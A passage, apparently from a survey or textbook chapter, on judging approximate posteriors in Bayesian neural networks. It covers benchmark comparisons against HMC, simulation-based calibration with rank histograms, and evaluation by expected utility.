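In this example, the true intercept and slope are −1 and −2, and only about 2.5% of draws from the prior are as extreme. With so few data, the prior pulls the exact posterior away from the true values, and a wider distribution puts more mass near them. If the true weights were drawn from the prior, no forecast could have a higher test log-likelihood on average than the exact posterior's. Deshpande and colleagues also expect the effect to disappear as the data grow if the model is correct, but note that real models essentially never are.

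### Ten methods against HMC

For neural networks, the clearest evidence comes from *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019), which compared ten methods with HMC on problems small enough to plot. (The lead author is Jiayu Yao; Yuling Yao led the work on the Pareto k̂ diagnostic.) The regression networks had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units, a standard normal prior and the true noise level.

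The experiments use two regression tasks. On the mismatched task, the data follow a smooth cubic curve, and the model allows for far more variation than the curve has. The training inputs leave a gap between −1 and 1, where HMC's forecast widens. On the matched task, the data follow an oscillating curve that varies about as much as the model assumes, and only two of the 82 training inputs lie in the middle region.

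Probabilistic backpropagation, one of the methods in the table, passes distributions through the network instead of sampled weights. SGHMC is the minibatch sampler from the ResNet-20 comparison. A higher log-likelihood is better.

| method | mismatched: test log-likelihood | mismatched: interval width | matched: test log-likelihood | matched: coverage | matched: interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
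| HMC | −0.42 | 3.09 | −1.40 | 0.86 | 1.79 |
| SGHMC | −0.53 | 3.71 | −1.27 | 0.86 | 2.62 |
| ensemble | −0.27 | 2.12 | −6.65 | 0.84 | 1.50 |
| Bayes by Backprop | −0.45 | 3.24 | −41.12 | 0.46 | 1.67 |
| probabilistic backpropagation | −0.25 | 2.01 | −106.78 | 0.32 | 0.81 |

On the mismatched task, probabilistic backpropagation had the best score and HMC had one of the worst. Their average forecasts were almost identical, but probabilistic backpropagation gave far less uncertainty in the gap. This improved its score because the curve has no unexpected changes there. SGHMC had the worst score, although Yao and colleagues judged its forecasts the most similar to HMC's.

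Coverage was 1.00 for every method on this task, so it did not distinguish them. The test targets seem to have contained no noise, since probabilistic backpropagation missed them by only 0.12 on average, while the noise in the training data has a standard deviation of 0.5. An interval that allows for that noise will nearly always contain a noise-free target.

On the matched task, the scores were informative. HMC's coverage was 0.86 and that of Bayes by Backprop was 0.46. Probabilistic backpropagation, which won on the other task, came last. Bayes by Backprop's intervals were nearly as wide as HMC's, and its coverage was low mostly because they were in the wrong place. Its typical error was 2.33, compared with 0.85 for HMC.

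Even here, the scores are an imperfect guide to the quality of the posterior. SGHMC had the same coverage as HMC, but its intervals were 46% wider, so a reader comparing only coverage would wrongly conclude that the two posteriors agree. In classification with a matched model, a matrix-variate Gaussian had the highest accuracy, 0.86 against 0.83 for HMC, but a far worse test log-likelihood, −2.36 against −0.34.

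Yao and colleagues also tested whether poor optimisation was the cause. They started three of the variational methods, including Bayes by Backprop, from the average of the HMC draws, and the forecasts hardly improved. On the mismatched task, they then built a Gaussian with the mean and full covariance matrix of the HMC draws, and its forecasts still differed greatly from HMC's. This suggests that the Gaussian family is the main limit, at least for networks this small.

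The matched task worked as a test because Yao and colleagues chose the data to suit the model. With real data, nobody knows how well the prior matches, so a low score could come from the model or from the inference.

### Simulating the data from the model

One can guarantee a match by letting the model generate the data. Simulation-based calibration does this, and it checks the posterior itself instead of the forecasts. Yao and colleagues adapted it to variational inference in their 2018 work on the Pareto diagnostic:

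1. Draw a weight setting w from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from the likelihood at that w.
3. Fit q to the simulated data.
4. For each weight, compute the probability under q of a value below the true one. With draws from q instead of a formula, this is the rank of the true value among them.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of these probabilities for each weight.

If q is the exact posterior, every histogram is flat apart from sampling noise. Given the simulated data, the true w is one more draw from the posterior, so it is equally likely to have any rank. *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) explains this as a guessing game. If someone hides the true value among draws from the exact posterior, no strategy can find it more often than chance.

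According to *Deep inference of simulated strong lenses in ground-based surveys* (2025), a U-shaped histogram means that the approximation is too narrow on average, a hump-shaped one means that it is too wide, and a lopsided one means that it is biased.

The linear model with ten weights produces two of these shapes from the same q. For a single weight, q has a variance of 5.0 and the posterior has a variance of 9.1, so only 38% of the true values fall in the middle half of q, instead of 50%, which gives a U. For the output f, q is too wide, and 89% of the true values fall in the middle half, which gives a hump. When forecasts matter, it is therefore worth computing ranks for the network's outputs as well as its weights.

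For a neural network, ranks of individual weights can be misleading. Suppose q always covers only the peak of the two-weight posterior where w₁ is positive. In half of the simulations the true w₁ is negative and falls below nearly all of q's mass. The ranks then pile up at the low end of the histogram, which makes q look biased upwards even if the forecasts are exactly right.

Mean-field approximations nearly always fail a test for a flat histogram because they are too narrow. Yao and colleagues therefore test only whether the histogram is symmetric, which shows whether the centre of q is right on average. In a regression with 100 coefficients and 1,000 simulated data sets, the histograms they show for two coefficients were U-shaped but symmetric, while the estimates of the noise level were too high. Mean-field inference overestimated the spread of the school effects in the original form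 of the eight-schools model and underestimated it in the rewritten form.

A failed test proves that q is not the exact posterior, but q can pass and still be a poor approximation. The result is an average over all the data sets that the prior can generate, and it applies to the real data only if the model is right. The usual version also tests each weight separately, so it does not detect missing correlations.

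The cancer data set from the k̂ discussion shows the problem with averaging. Yao and colleagues found that mean-field inference badly underestimated one coefficient because q was a spike at zero, yet that coefficient passed the symmetry test. Its prior is symmetric around zero, so a q that always concentrates near zero is too low as often as too high.

In the extreme case, q equals the prior whatever the data. The true weights and the draws from q then come from the same distribution, so every rank histogram is flat, for both weights and outputs. *Learning the cosmic-ray background of Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes with normalizing flows* (2026) states that a calibrated posterior may carry little information and that the test is only a necessary condition. This weakness matters a great deal for wide mean-field networks, which drift towards the prior.

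Ranking by a quantity that depends on the data makes it possible to detect a q that is just the prior. One such quantity is the log-likelihood of the simulated data, computed under the true weights and under each draw from q. If q is the correct posterior, the rank histogram is still flat. If q is the prior, its draws usually fit the data much worse than the true weights do, so the true weights would nearly always rank near the top.

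The other obstacle is computation, because a variational BNN has to be trained again for each simulated data set. Thousands of simulations are feasible in the astrophysics papers because one trained network gives an approximate posterior for any data set.

### Judging inference by its decisions

Farquhar rejects the premise that an approximation is good when it is close to the exact posterior. There are many ways to measure closeness, including the two directions of the KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance, and each can apply to weights, functions or forecasts. The best approximation depends on the measure, and he sees no reason to call any measure the correct one. The classical arguments for Bayesian inference don't give a way to rank approximations either, because they show that only exact updating is rational, which puts every approximation in the same class.

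He proposes measuring the expected utility of q on the task it will be used for. He averages the loss over test data and over weights drawn from q, extending an argument that Key and colleagues made in 1999 for misspecified models. Taken literally, this average does not reward uncertainty, because it scores each weight setting separately. The proposal is stronger if we choose an action using the forecast averaged over q and then score that action.

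A clinic might have to choose between referring a patient to a specialist at a cost of 1 and doing nothing, which costs 10 if the patient is ill. Referral is the better choice when the probability of illness exceeds 0.1. If the exact forecast is 0.30 and q gives 0.12, the clinic refers the patient either way, so the error of 0.18 has no effect. If the exact forecast is 0.12 and q gives 0.09, the clinic does nothing, and its expected cost rises from 1 to 1.2. The smaller error does more harm because it crosses the threshold, which no distance between posteriors takes into account.

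This view is right if the purpose is forecasting. There is no particular reason to expect exact inference under a wrong model to produce good decisions, and Deshpande and colleagues agree that test log-likelihood can be a compelling measure for prediction. But it cannot replace every other utility. In one of their examples, a model with the wrong average but the right shape of noise had a higher log-likelihood than its rival (−1.389 against −1.420) but a larger typical error (1.025 against 1.000). Heek objects to the utility view because one utility tests only one use, whereas forecasts that are both calibrated and sharp serve many.

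Farquhar also looked for tasks that depend on specifically Bayesian abilities, such as choosing which examples to label next, but found that results on this task can be misleading too. The chosen examples are not a random sample, which biases training, and removing the bias can reverse the ranking of the approximations.

Expected utility is the wrong measure when the goal is the posterior itself. In the example of Deshpande and colleagues, the slope's posterior was needed to judge whether y depends on x. Expected utility also assumes that future data resemble the test data. Probabilistic backpropagation would score best on the mismatched task of Yao and colleagues under almost any utility, because the true curve is smooth across the gap. If the curve had oscillated there, as it does in the matched task, the same confidence would have been a serious mistake, and no one could have told from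 the training data which case applied.
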